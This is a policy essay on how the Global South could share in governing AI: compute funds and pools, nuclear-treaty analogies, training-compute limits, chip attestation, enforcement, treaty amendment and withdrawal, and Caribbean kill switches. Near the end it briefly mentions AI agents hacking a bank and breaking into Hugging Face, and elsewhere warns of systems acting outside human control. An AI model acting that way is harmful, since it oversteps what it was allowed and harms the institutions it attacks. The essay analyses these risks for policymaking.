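António Guterres asked for a 3 billion dollar fund at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 to pay for skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems" in developing countries, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*. He said this was less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue. He was still proposing the fund in Bridgetown nine months later. By then the emphasis had moved towards the skills and institutions that countries need to oversee AI, judging by Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations*.

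Nobody has promised to pay. In the summer of 2025, Guterres presented options for voluntary financing, and Berliner Zeitung reports that the Bridgetown statement sets a target of about 3 billion dollars in initial pledges without naming a donor.

The fund is small for buying compute. The five American companies in the World Bank's figure spend as much in about a day and a half. At roughly 50,000 dollars per installed chip, including its share of the building and power supply, the whole fund would buy 60,000 chips, slightly more than the old American quota for a single country. The fund is also supposed to pay for training and data. It could do much more good by renting compute for researchers or paying for the local-language tests that the UN's scientific panel considers such good value.

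Nobody has settled who would allocate the money either. The expert group that counted 118 excluded states in 2024 had suggested an independently governed fund that would accept chips and computing time as well as cash. The most relevant model is the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. Its board has twenty voting members, ten from donors and ten from recipient countries and civil society, and a contested decision needs two-thirds of each group. An independent panel of specialists reviews applications. Donors have contributed tens of billions of dollars even though they cannot decide a contested vote alone.

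A majority on a fund's board does not guarantee that the fund will have money. Developing countries hold 14 of the 26 seats on the board of the UN climate fund for loss and damage, which opened in 2024. By 2025 governments had pledged less than 800 million dollars to it, a tiny part of the damage it was set up to address. Southern governments may have to choose between a majority on the board of a small fund and half the votes in a large one. Because compute costs so much, half the votes in a large fund would be the better choice for it.

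### A pool with conditions

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, thinks governments should stop choosing between free access and refusal. He compares three policies. If states restrict access and offer no alternative, users move to smuggled chips, offshore providers and informal channels where nobody can observe them. He cites a network that used false papers to ship at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. If states restrict access but offer subsidised computing in a monitored cloud, more users stay where auditors can see them. He prefers a third policy, in which models circulate widely and safeguards are built into the hardware.

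The second policy amounts to an international pool of compute that gives access in exchange for compliance. The International Atomic Energy Agency has run a similar arrangement since 2019, a bank of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. A state can buy reactor fuel from the bank if its normal supply fails for political reasons. To qualify, the state must have agreed to full inspections, and the agency must not have found that it diverted nuclear material.

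- The American government, the European Union, Kuwait, Norway, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan paid for the bank, along with an American charity that gave 50 million dollars of the 150 million.
- The agency's director general decides on each request, following criteria set in advance.
- The Board of Governors approved the plan in December 2010 by 28 votes to none. Argentina, Brazil, Ecuador, South Africa, Tunisia and Venezuela abstained.

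Several developing countries abstained because they feared that a guaranteed supply of fuel would become an argument against letting them enrich uranium themselves. A country with access to a compute pool could face the same argument against building its own data centres. Under the fuel bank's rules, states do not give up any rights by using it, and an AI compute pool would need a similar clause.

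The uranium bank is a reserve that no state has yet drawn on. A compute pool would be used daily, so a government that lost access would be affected immediately. The eligibility rules and the votes needed to change them would therefore matter far more. Fixed criteria applied by an official leave less room for favouritism than a vote on each request, but the official would still need protection from the biggest donors, who could threaten to stop funding the pool.

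### The nuclear bargain

The uranium bank is a late addition to an older exchange. In December 1953 US President Dwight Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology under international supervision. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned this offer into a general agreement. States without nuclear weapons promised never to get them and accepted inspections, and in return they kept an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, with help from more advanced countries. The five states that could keep their weapons, which were also the permanent members of the UN Security Council, promised to negotiate disarmament.

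Several people propose a similar bargain for AI, with testing and monitoring in place of nuclear inspections and compute in place of reactors. The nuclear record gives them some support. In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that fifteen or more states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and South Africa run power reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency also helps about 150 countries with uses such as radiotherapy and pest control, which have been the real benefit for most poor countries. Members fund this help mainly through voluntary contributions, and the agency's Board, where Southern countries hold just under or just over half the seats, approves the projects.

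Nuclear suppliers changed the terms of access by themselves. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven exporting states then met privately in London and agreed on stricter conditions for sales. Importing countries that had kept their promises had no say in these conditions. The exporters' group, now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, has 48 members and decides by consensus. In 2008 it exempted India at the urging of the United States, although India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan has never received such an exemption.

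Tahir concludes from American sanctions on Pakistan that knowledge "was leased, with the lessor retaining the right of eviction". But Pakistan had stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and was building a bomb, so its treatment is weak evidence of how the bargain works for states that accept it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is better evidence for his point, because it tightened the terms for everyone. A similar bargain on AI would need a rule barring exporters from adding conditions outside the body where buyers vote. The American government would be very unlikely to accept that rule, because it would give up a power it uses every year.

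Chips also differ from reactors in ways that favour the supplier. A reactor can run for sixty years on fuel available from several countries, while advanced chips need replacing every few years and almost all come from a handful of companies. However, a country can copy an open-weight model in an afternoon, and no supplier can take it back. Gomes considers such models one of the most practical routes to AI capacity for countries without training hardware, because smaller versions run on ordinary servers. A bargain that gave up the right to use them would be bad for most of the South.

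### Limits on frontier training

Supporters of limits on AI training argue that the limits would benefit everyone. Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council in September 2026 that an AI system acting outside human control is a danger no state can contain alone, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). A country with no frontier developers and few cyber specialists has the most to lose if such a system attacks hospitals or banks. A limit on the largest training runs would barely restrict that country, which was never going to carry one out. Some governments already find this argument persuasive. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that the Finnish minister Lulu Ranne saw the Bridgetown summit as a response to the Finnish and Norwegian leaders' appeal for control of frontier models.

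Pakistan's warning about gatekeeping is a reply to this argument. In The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (2026), its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, welcomes the recognition that competitive pressure is driving a race nobody can win safely, but objects to a few states setting the pace for the rest. On 24 November Pakistan's ambassador, Syed Haider Shah, added that security measures must not be used to cut other countries off from technology and infrastructure, and that every state keeps its right to peaceful use, according to the Turkish news report *Pakistan BM Daimi Temsilcisi Shah, nükleer komutada yapay zeka kullanımına karşı çıktı*. His wording is close to that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Pakistan has always refused to sign.

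Complaints about restricted access to technology are older than the debate about slowing down AI. In 2024 a Pakistani diplomat, Usman Jadoon, told the Council that the Global South would fall further behind unless governments removed "all undue restrictions" on new technology, according to Arab News, which gave American export controls as an example. Sceptics can fairly say that Pakistan would object to any limit that affected its own programmes, since it has military reasons to want chips. The United States also has military reasons to refuse them.

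Others without Pakistan's history share its worry. At the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026, the former president of Mongolia, Nambaryn Enkhbayar, said that "governance is not about regulating at the very beginning" and that countries first had to be able to take part in the AI economy (Chen 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*). Brad Smith of Microsoft, which sells AI services, told the Bridgetown summit that AI needed to spread faster in the Global South, dpa-AFX reported.

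Whether a limit amounts to gatekeeping depends first on where it is set. The EU's AI law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which triggers extra duties but no ban. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. Ten thousand of them would therefore reach the EU's threshold in about a month:

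10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

At 50,000 dollars each, 10,000 chips would cost half the budget of Pakistan's billion-dollar programme. An international ban at that scale would stop a middle-income country from training a national model well behind the frontier. Reaching a threshold a hundred times higher would take 100,000 chips running for more than nine months, which only a few companies and governments could manage. A Southern government could accept the higher limit and still oppose the lower one.

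The form of the limit matters as much as its level. A ceiling that applies to everyone would narrow the gap that Dar complained about by holding back the leaders while others catch up. Licences granted only to some companies would widen it, as would a limit enforced by refusing chips to particular countries. Even under a common ceiling, the leaders would keep their existing models, their staff and millions of chips for other work. Still, Pakistan's objection applies much more strongly to licences and chip quotas than to a common ceiling.

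Better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing, so a compute ceiling has to come down over the years to have the same effect. Each reduction brings the ceiling closer to the amount of compute a middle-income country might use. Southern governments could protect themselves by asking that any reduction require a separate majority of states without frontier developers. Supporters of strict limits would dislike that rule because it would slow the body's response to a new danger.

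The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have not agreed to any such limit. In an essay cited by Berliner Zeitung, the UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill and Renata Dwan recall that both stayed out of earlier major safety initiatives. If that continues, a limit would apply only to states that were never close to reaching it, and Dar's description would be accurate.

### Rules built into the chips

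Limits on training need some way to check what happens inside a data centre. One proposal is to have the chips report on themselves, a technique called attestation, which works in four steps:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and keeps the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, it records which software it is running and signs the record with the secret key.
3. A computer elsewhere checks the signature and compares the software with an approved list.
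4. If the check fails, the chip runs only small jobs, or none.

Current Nvidia chips can do the first three steps, which customers use to protect confidential data. The fourth is still a proposal for AI training. Gomes discusses versions of it, including a design called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) and limits on computing by chips that do not report. He also lists location checks to counter smuggling.

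Critics fear that chips with built-in access controls would leave Southern states subject to rules they cannot govern. That would depend on who controls the manufacturer's keys, the approved list, the computer that does the checking, and updates to the chip's internal software. If an American company held all of them under American law, the fear would be justified. A rule change in Washington would then take effect in an Accra data centre through a software update. Ghana's parliament would have no part in the change, and its courts could do little to stop it. This goes further than present export controls, which mostly take effect when a chip is sold. Mia Mottley, by contrast, wants an emergency switch that the buyer would control.

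In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible hidden controls in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that there were any. If China, which has its own chip industry, cannot easily verify that an American chip has no hidden controls, countries without such an industry have little chance of doing so.

Engineers can design chips that accept an update only after several parties have signed it. If five regional bodies each held a signing key and an update needed four signatures, no single region could change the rules or block a change, but any two could block one together. If Africa and Latin America each held a key, their governments could jointly veto new restrictions, and the chips would enforce the veto. They would need engineers who could read an update before signing it, and the manufacturer could still sell its next generation of chips on different terms.

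Monitoring could also improve access. An exporter that can check how a chip is used has less reason to refuse the sale, so hardware checks might replace country-by-country quotas like those the United States tried in 2025. For Egypt or Pakistan, a monitored chip could be better than a licence that Washington might withdraw.

The burden would fall unevenly at first, because most of the chips already in American and Chinese data centres cannot enforce such limits, while a country only now starting to buy would get the new, monitored kind. Gomes treats this older hardware as one of the main problems of the transition. An agreement that was fair to latecomers would have to cover the older chips as well, for instance by letting inspectors visit the largest existing data centres until the owners had replaced them. Data centres in Virginia and Accra would then face the same checks, and an inspector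 from Ghana could be among those who read the results.

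## Enforcement, amendment and exit

An inspector who finds a forbidden training run, whether in Virginia or Accra, can only report it. Others must decide whether the report shows a breach and how to respond. Many proposals for an AI body copy the IAEA's procedure, whose final step is referral to the UN Security Council.

### From the inspectors to the Council

The IAEA handles a suspected breach in four steps:

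1. Inspectors report to the director general, who informs the Board of Governors. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the agency doesn't need proof that a state is diverting nuclear material, only an inability to verify that it isn't. In practice it saves referral for fairly clear and serious cases.
2. The 35 governors decide, by simple majority, whether the state has broken its inspection agreement.
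3. If it has, the Board reports the case to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.
4. The Council may order sanctions or force, and each government then applies the sanctions on its own territory.

The IAEA's Board of Governors can cut off technical help, and its General Conference can suspend a state's membership rights if the Board recommends it, but neither can impose sanctions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no penalties either. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) describes the agency as a supplier of information to the UN Security Council and member states.

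The Board has reported six states to the Council.

| State | Year of report | What the Council did |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | Condemned breaches of the disarmament terms it had imposed after the Gulf War |
| Romania | 1992 | Nothing; a new government had disclosed its predecessor's breach |
| North Korea | 1993 and 2003 | Asked it in 1993 to stay in the treaty; imposed sanctions only after its nuclear test in 2006 |
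| Libya | 2004 | Welcomed its decision to give up its weapons programme |
| Iran | 2006 | Imposed sanctions from December 2006 |
| Syria | 2011 | Nothing |

The IAEA's Board of Governors, where the Global South holds about half the seats, voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to report Syria to the UN Security Council over a suspected reactor that Israel had bombed in 2007. Russia and China voted against, and as permanent members of the Council, either could still block action on the board's decision by vetoing a resolution. The Council never adopted one.

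An AI body with the same rules would have the same weakness. Despite the objections of the American or Chinese government, the body's board might find that a company from that country had broken a testing rule, but the government could then veto any penalty. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) concludes that an AI regime needs some way to stop powerful states from shielding themselves.

The IAEA has 178 members, and most assessments rate its monitoring as a success, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) credits its inspectors with uncovering undeclared work in Iran and discrepancies in North Korea's declarations. But detecting a breach does not end it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that the IAEA Board's resolution of June 2025, which found Iran in breach,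 came years after the violations. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in nine days later. The UN Security Council had authorised neither attack.

Referral to the UN Security Council is a real threat to states with no protector among its five permanent members, including much of the Global South. A rule enforced this way would probably bind Ghana more tightly than a close ally of China or the United States.

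The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran stopped permanent members of the UN Security Council from using their vetoes to block the return of sanctions. If one of the negotiating powers complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. France, Germany and the United Kingdom complained in August 2025. A resolution to continue the relief got only four votes, and the sanctions returned in September, though Russia and China refused to recognise them. An AI treaty could copy this rule, but the permanent members would be much less willing to accept it for themselves than they were for Iran. More countries would also need the right to complain, because no African or Latin American government had it under the Iran deal.

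### Penalties without the Council

The General Assembly is the obvious alternative to the Security Council. It already receives the IAEA's reports on breaches, and since 2022 it has met to debate any Security Council veto within ten working days. Its recommendations are not binding, but they can help willing governments justify acting together.

Treaty members can also punish a fellow member. In 2017 Russia vetoed resolutions to extend an international investigation into chemical attacks in Syria. In 2021 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, none of which had a veto, voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's voting rights. Syria lost little in practice, because it had not joined the convention to gain a vote.

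Gomes, who wants an IAEA-like regime for chips, proposes penalties that escalate to the loss of shared compute. A first breach would bring mandatory correction and closer monitoring. If it continued, the body running the regime would suspend the offender's certification, which would restrict its use of compatible infrastructure. Serious or repeated breaches would go to an enforcement body made up of many states, and the offender could lose access to shared compute. Gomes concedes that export controls would still depend on governments acting together, since the regime could not impose them.

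This penalty works best against those who depend on the pool. A Kenyan university could lose its research programme in a day, while the United States, which has about three-quarters of the world's known GPU performance, would lose nothing. Founders could reduce the imbalance by requiring several regions to approve a suspension and by exempting hospitals and universities that had no part in the breach.

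Trade measures have a better record. Parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed not to buy ozone-depleting chemicals from countries outside the treaty, which gave producers a strong reason to join. A similar rule for AI could keep models from an unco-operative country out of participating markets. Macron's proposal to tie market access to the principles of the Paris call is a version of this. The European Union, with some 450 million consumers, could use such a condition to put pressure on AI developers, and so could India.

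Small countries have much less leverage. Antigua and Barbuda won a case at the World Trade Organization against American restrictions on online gambling. In 2007 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by suspending American intellectual property rights worth up to $21 million a year. The two governments had still not settled the dispute more than fifteen years later.

Some proposals would concentrate enforcement even more than the Security Council does. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty to stop anyone from building AI able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, so it would affect national projects in middle-income countries. An executive council, which would at first include only the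 United States and China, would judge breaches. It could order extra monitoring, make a state give up its hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions" that range from sabotage to military strikes.

The council would decide by consensus, with no exception for a member accused of a breach, so any party could complain about an American training run, but a surprise inspection would need American consent. Scher and colleagues defend the council's small size on the grounds that it reflects who leads in AI and allows rules to change quickly when a mistake could kill everyone. They leave room for more members and expect other powerful states to bargain for places. A government that joined without that bargaining power would promise not to retaliate against strikes that met the treaty's conditions, but would have no seat on the council that reviewed them.

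### Article 108 and the enlargement of 1965

The Security Council's composition still looks much like it did in 1945 because the rules for changing it are so demanding. Under Article 108 of the UN Charter, two-thirds of the General Assembly must adopt an amendment, and two-thirds of the member states (129 of 193), including all five permanent members, must then ratify it. Ratification in the United States needs two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 of its 100 senators could block a reform that every other government had accepted.

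The UN Security Council has grown only once. By December 1963, decolonisation had helped raise the UN's membership from 51 to more than 110, and African, Asian and Latin American states held about two-thirds of the votes in the General Assembly. The Assembly voted by 97 to 11, with four abstentions, to add four elected seats to the Council, increasing the total from eleven to fifteen. Of the permanent members, only China, whose seat the government in Taiwan then held, voted in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, while the United Kingdom and the United States abstained. All five nevertheless ratified the amendment, which took effect on 31 August 1965.

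The permanent members of the UN Security Council probably accepted its enlargement in the 1960s because it took little power from them. The new members had no veto, and neither Washington nor Moscow wanted to be the one to refuse newly independent states whose support both were seeking. The same conditions could help states excluded from an AI body gain seats, but only seats that leave the leading states' power largely intact.

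Wang lists the attempts at Security Council reform that have stalled since the Assembly set up a working group on it in 1993. They include the joint bid by Brazil, Germany, India and Japan for permanent seats, an expert panel's 2004 plans, and the negotiations that began in 2009. The permanent members did not have to block any of these attempts, because none won the two-thirds majority it needed in the Assembly. In 2005 the four candidates and the African Union failed to agree on a common text, partly because the African Union wanted a veto for new permanent members. Rivals such as Italy, Mexico and Pakistan also opposed the four. Some of the disagreements that stalled reform were therefore between Southern governments. Wang's own plan to let large majorities override a veto would need ratification by the five states whose vetoes it weakens.

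Article 109 of the UN Charter allows for a conference to review the Charter, and it required the General Assembly to consider calling one if none had met within ten years. In 1955 the Assembly decided to hold a conference "at an appropriate time", but it has never set a date.

### Keeping the first members from staying in charge

Even a fixed review date may change little. The International Monetary Fund must review its members' quotas at least every five years. The review that ended in 2023 raised every quota by half, so each country's share stayed the same.

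A review date has more force if the agreement lapses unless members renew it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, so in 1995 its members had to decide whether to extend it. States without nuclear weapons could have renewed it for a few years at a time and asked for progress on disarmament at each renewal. Instead, they gave up their best bargaining position by extending it indefinitely, in exchange for stronger five-yearly reviews and promises on disarmament and the Middle East. The reviews of 2005, 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final text.

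In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none sets out conditions under which its purpose is achieved and the whole treaty ends. Finke proposes a five-year limit on training compute, during which a new organisation would work out when relaxing the limit would be safe. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit for two more years or let it end. In his scenario the signatories are the NATO countries and China, so no African or Latin American government would take part in that decision.

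Expiry has drawbacks, as Finke acknowledges. Companies can prepare to resume large training runs the day a limit ends, and lobbyists can time their campaigns to the deadline. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. An AI treaty could avoid this by keeping its training limits in force until members changed them, while letting special seats or extra votes lapse after, say, six years unless two-thirds of all members renewed them.

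The leading states might object to losing their protection while remaining bound, but they could still withdraw, which would put pressure on the others to renew. Permanent inequality can also drive members out. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three-fifths of the battleship tonnage of the United States or Britain. Japan wanted equality, gave notice in 1934, and was free of the limits two years later.

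A formula can move seats without a vote by those who would lose them. After the 1920 census, the US Congress failed to redistribute seats in the House of Representatives because rural states would have lost some to states with growing cities. A 1929 law made the redistribution automatic. The IAEA's process is less automatic, since the sitting Board chooses the most advanced nuclear states for seats each year. Founders of an AI body would still have to agree on what the formula counts, but only once instead of at every review. Compute would favour the United States and China, and population would favour India.

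The Montreal Protocol offers a good model for amending the rules. Its parties can tighten the schedule for phasing out a chemical by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The new schedule binds all parties after six months, even those that voted against it. Governments could amend an AI testing standard the same way, though they would probably insist on a right to leave.

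An amendment can stall even when no single state can veto it. In 1999 the IAEA's members approved an increase in the Board from 35 seats to 43, but the change takes effect only when two-thirds of members accept it, and too few have. Maritime safety rules avoid this problem because technical amendments take effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with half the world's shipping tonnage, object.

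Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, amendments would take effect as soon as the executive council agreed. Other members could attend a review conference every three years and suggest changes, but the council could ignore them. Only two states could therefore amend the treaty, and they could do so easily. Even Article 108 of the UN Charter requires the consent of 129 countries.

### The review of the Global Digital Compact

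Governments adopted the UN's Global Digital Compact by consensus in 2024 and are due to review it in 2027. Two co-facilitators appointed by the president of the General Assembly will run the review. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, argues that a procedural decision on the review's scope may settle its outcome before most governments are paying attention.

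If the review has a narrow scope, governments would check progress on the Compact's own paragraphs. Schoemaker predicts that the result would be "accurate, uncontested and irrelevant to the architecture around it". If the scope is wide, they could also examine the network of AI institutes, the Chinese-led cooperation organisation, the OECD's principles and Pax Silica, an American-led effort to coordinate the supply chain for compute. Each of these decides its own membership, so outsiders have no standing in it. The review would be the only place where all the affected states could assess them together.

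Schoemaker works for a research centre of the United Nations University, so has some reason to favour a large role for the UN. A wide review would also bind none of these bodies. The United States, which rejects global governance of AI, could resist the scope or ignore the findings. But if the terms of the review exclude the outside bodies, Southern proposals about those bodies will be off the agenda, and nobody will need to argue against them.

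Southern governments have a decent chance of influencing this decision. Sweden and Zambia led the talks on the Compact, and Costa Rica and Spain led those that created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. If this pattern continues, one of the two co-facilitators will come from the Global South. Southern governments could make the modest request that each outside body publish its admission rules and explain who may attend its meetings. Schoemaker also suggests peer review, in which governments examine each other's conduct without binding powers, as they do with human rights at the UN. He warns that opening the process will achieve little without money for delegations that lack experts or travel budgets.

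### What a small state can do alone

A government can block an AI system within its territory. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children. Both restored access within about a month, after the company promised safeguards. Regulators in Britain and the EU were also pressing the company at the time. A small country acting alone may have less leverage, since Indonesia has more than 280 million people and Barbados, for example, has about 280,000.

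A country can also leave the body, or threaten to. The draft in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would let any member withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. Finke suggests four months, roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. The threat to leave is powerful when the other members need the country. Indonesia left the UN in January 1965 in protest at Malaysia's elected seat on the Security Council, but Malaysia kept the seat and Indonesia returned the following year.

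Under the Scher draft, leaving would be worse than staying. A departing state would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters during a one-year notice period, and it could still face military action after leaving if it tried to build a forbidden system. The draft's rationale is that superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. This is a serious argument, but the exit terms make consent when joining very important, because a poor country could not realistically withdraw it later.

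Mia Mottley wants an emergency cut-off switch to be a condition of sale, which does not require a treaty. The UN News Service reports that, when asked at the Bridgetown summit, she also agreed that a frontier laboratory should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a bank in Barbados.

The demands for a switch and for compensation cover different dangers. A switch works on systems that Barbados has bought. The government could cancel an account and block the connection by itself, but a contract could add duties for the supplier, such as revoking its agents' passwords, handing over records, and refunding the unused part of the fee. An agent that attacked a bank from servers abroad might have no Barbadian customer, so Barbados would have nothing to switch off. Hugging Face, likewise, had not bought the agents that broke into it. Compensation in such cases would require a law and a court able to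 collect from a foreign company. Barbados could ask suppliers to post a bond or buy insurance before they sell there, though that would not cover companies that never do.

Switching off an AI system can also harm the buyer. If a hospital has stopped training staff to work without it, switching it off might do more harm than leaving it on. A small state would therefore need a tested fallback, perhaps an older open-weight model on its own servers. The fallback would also help if the supplier's government cut off access first, which no purchase contract can prevent.

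Since 1979, Latin American and Caribbean governments have bought vaccines through a shared fund at the Pan American Health Organization, which gives suppliers one large customer instead of dozens of small ones. With a similar fund for AI services, a single legal team could write the cut-off clause into one contract for the whole Caribbean.
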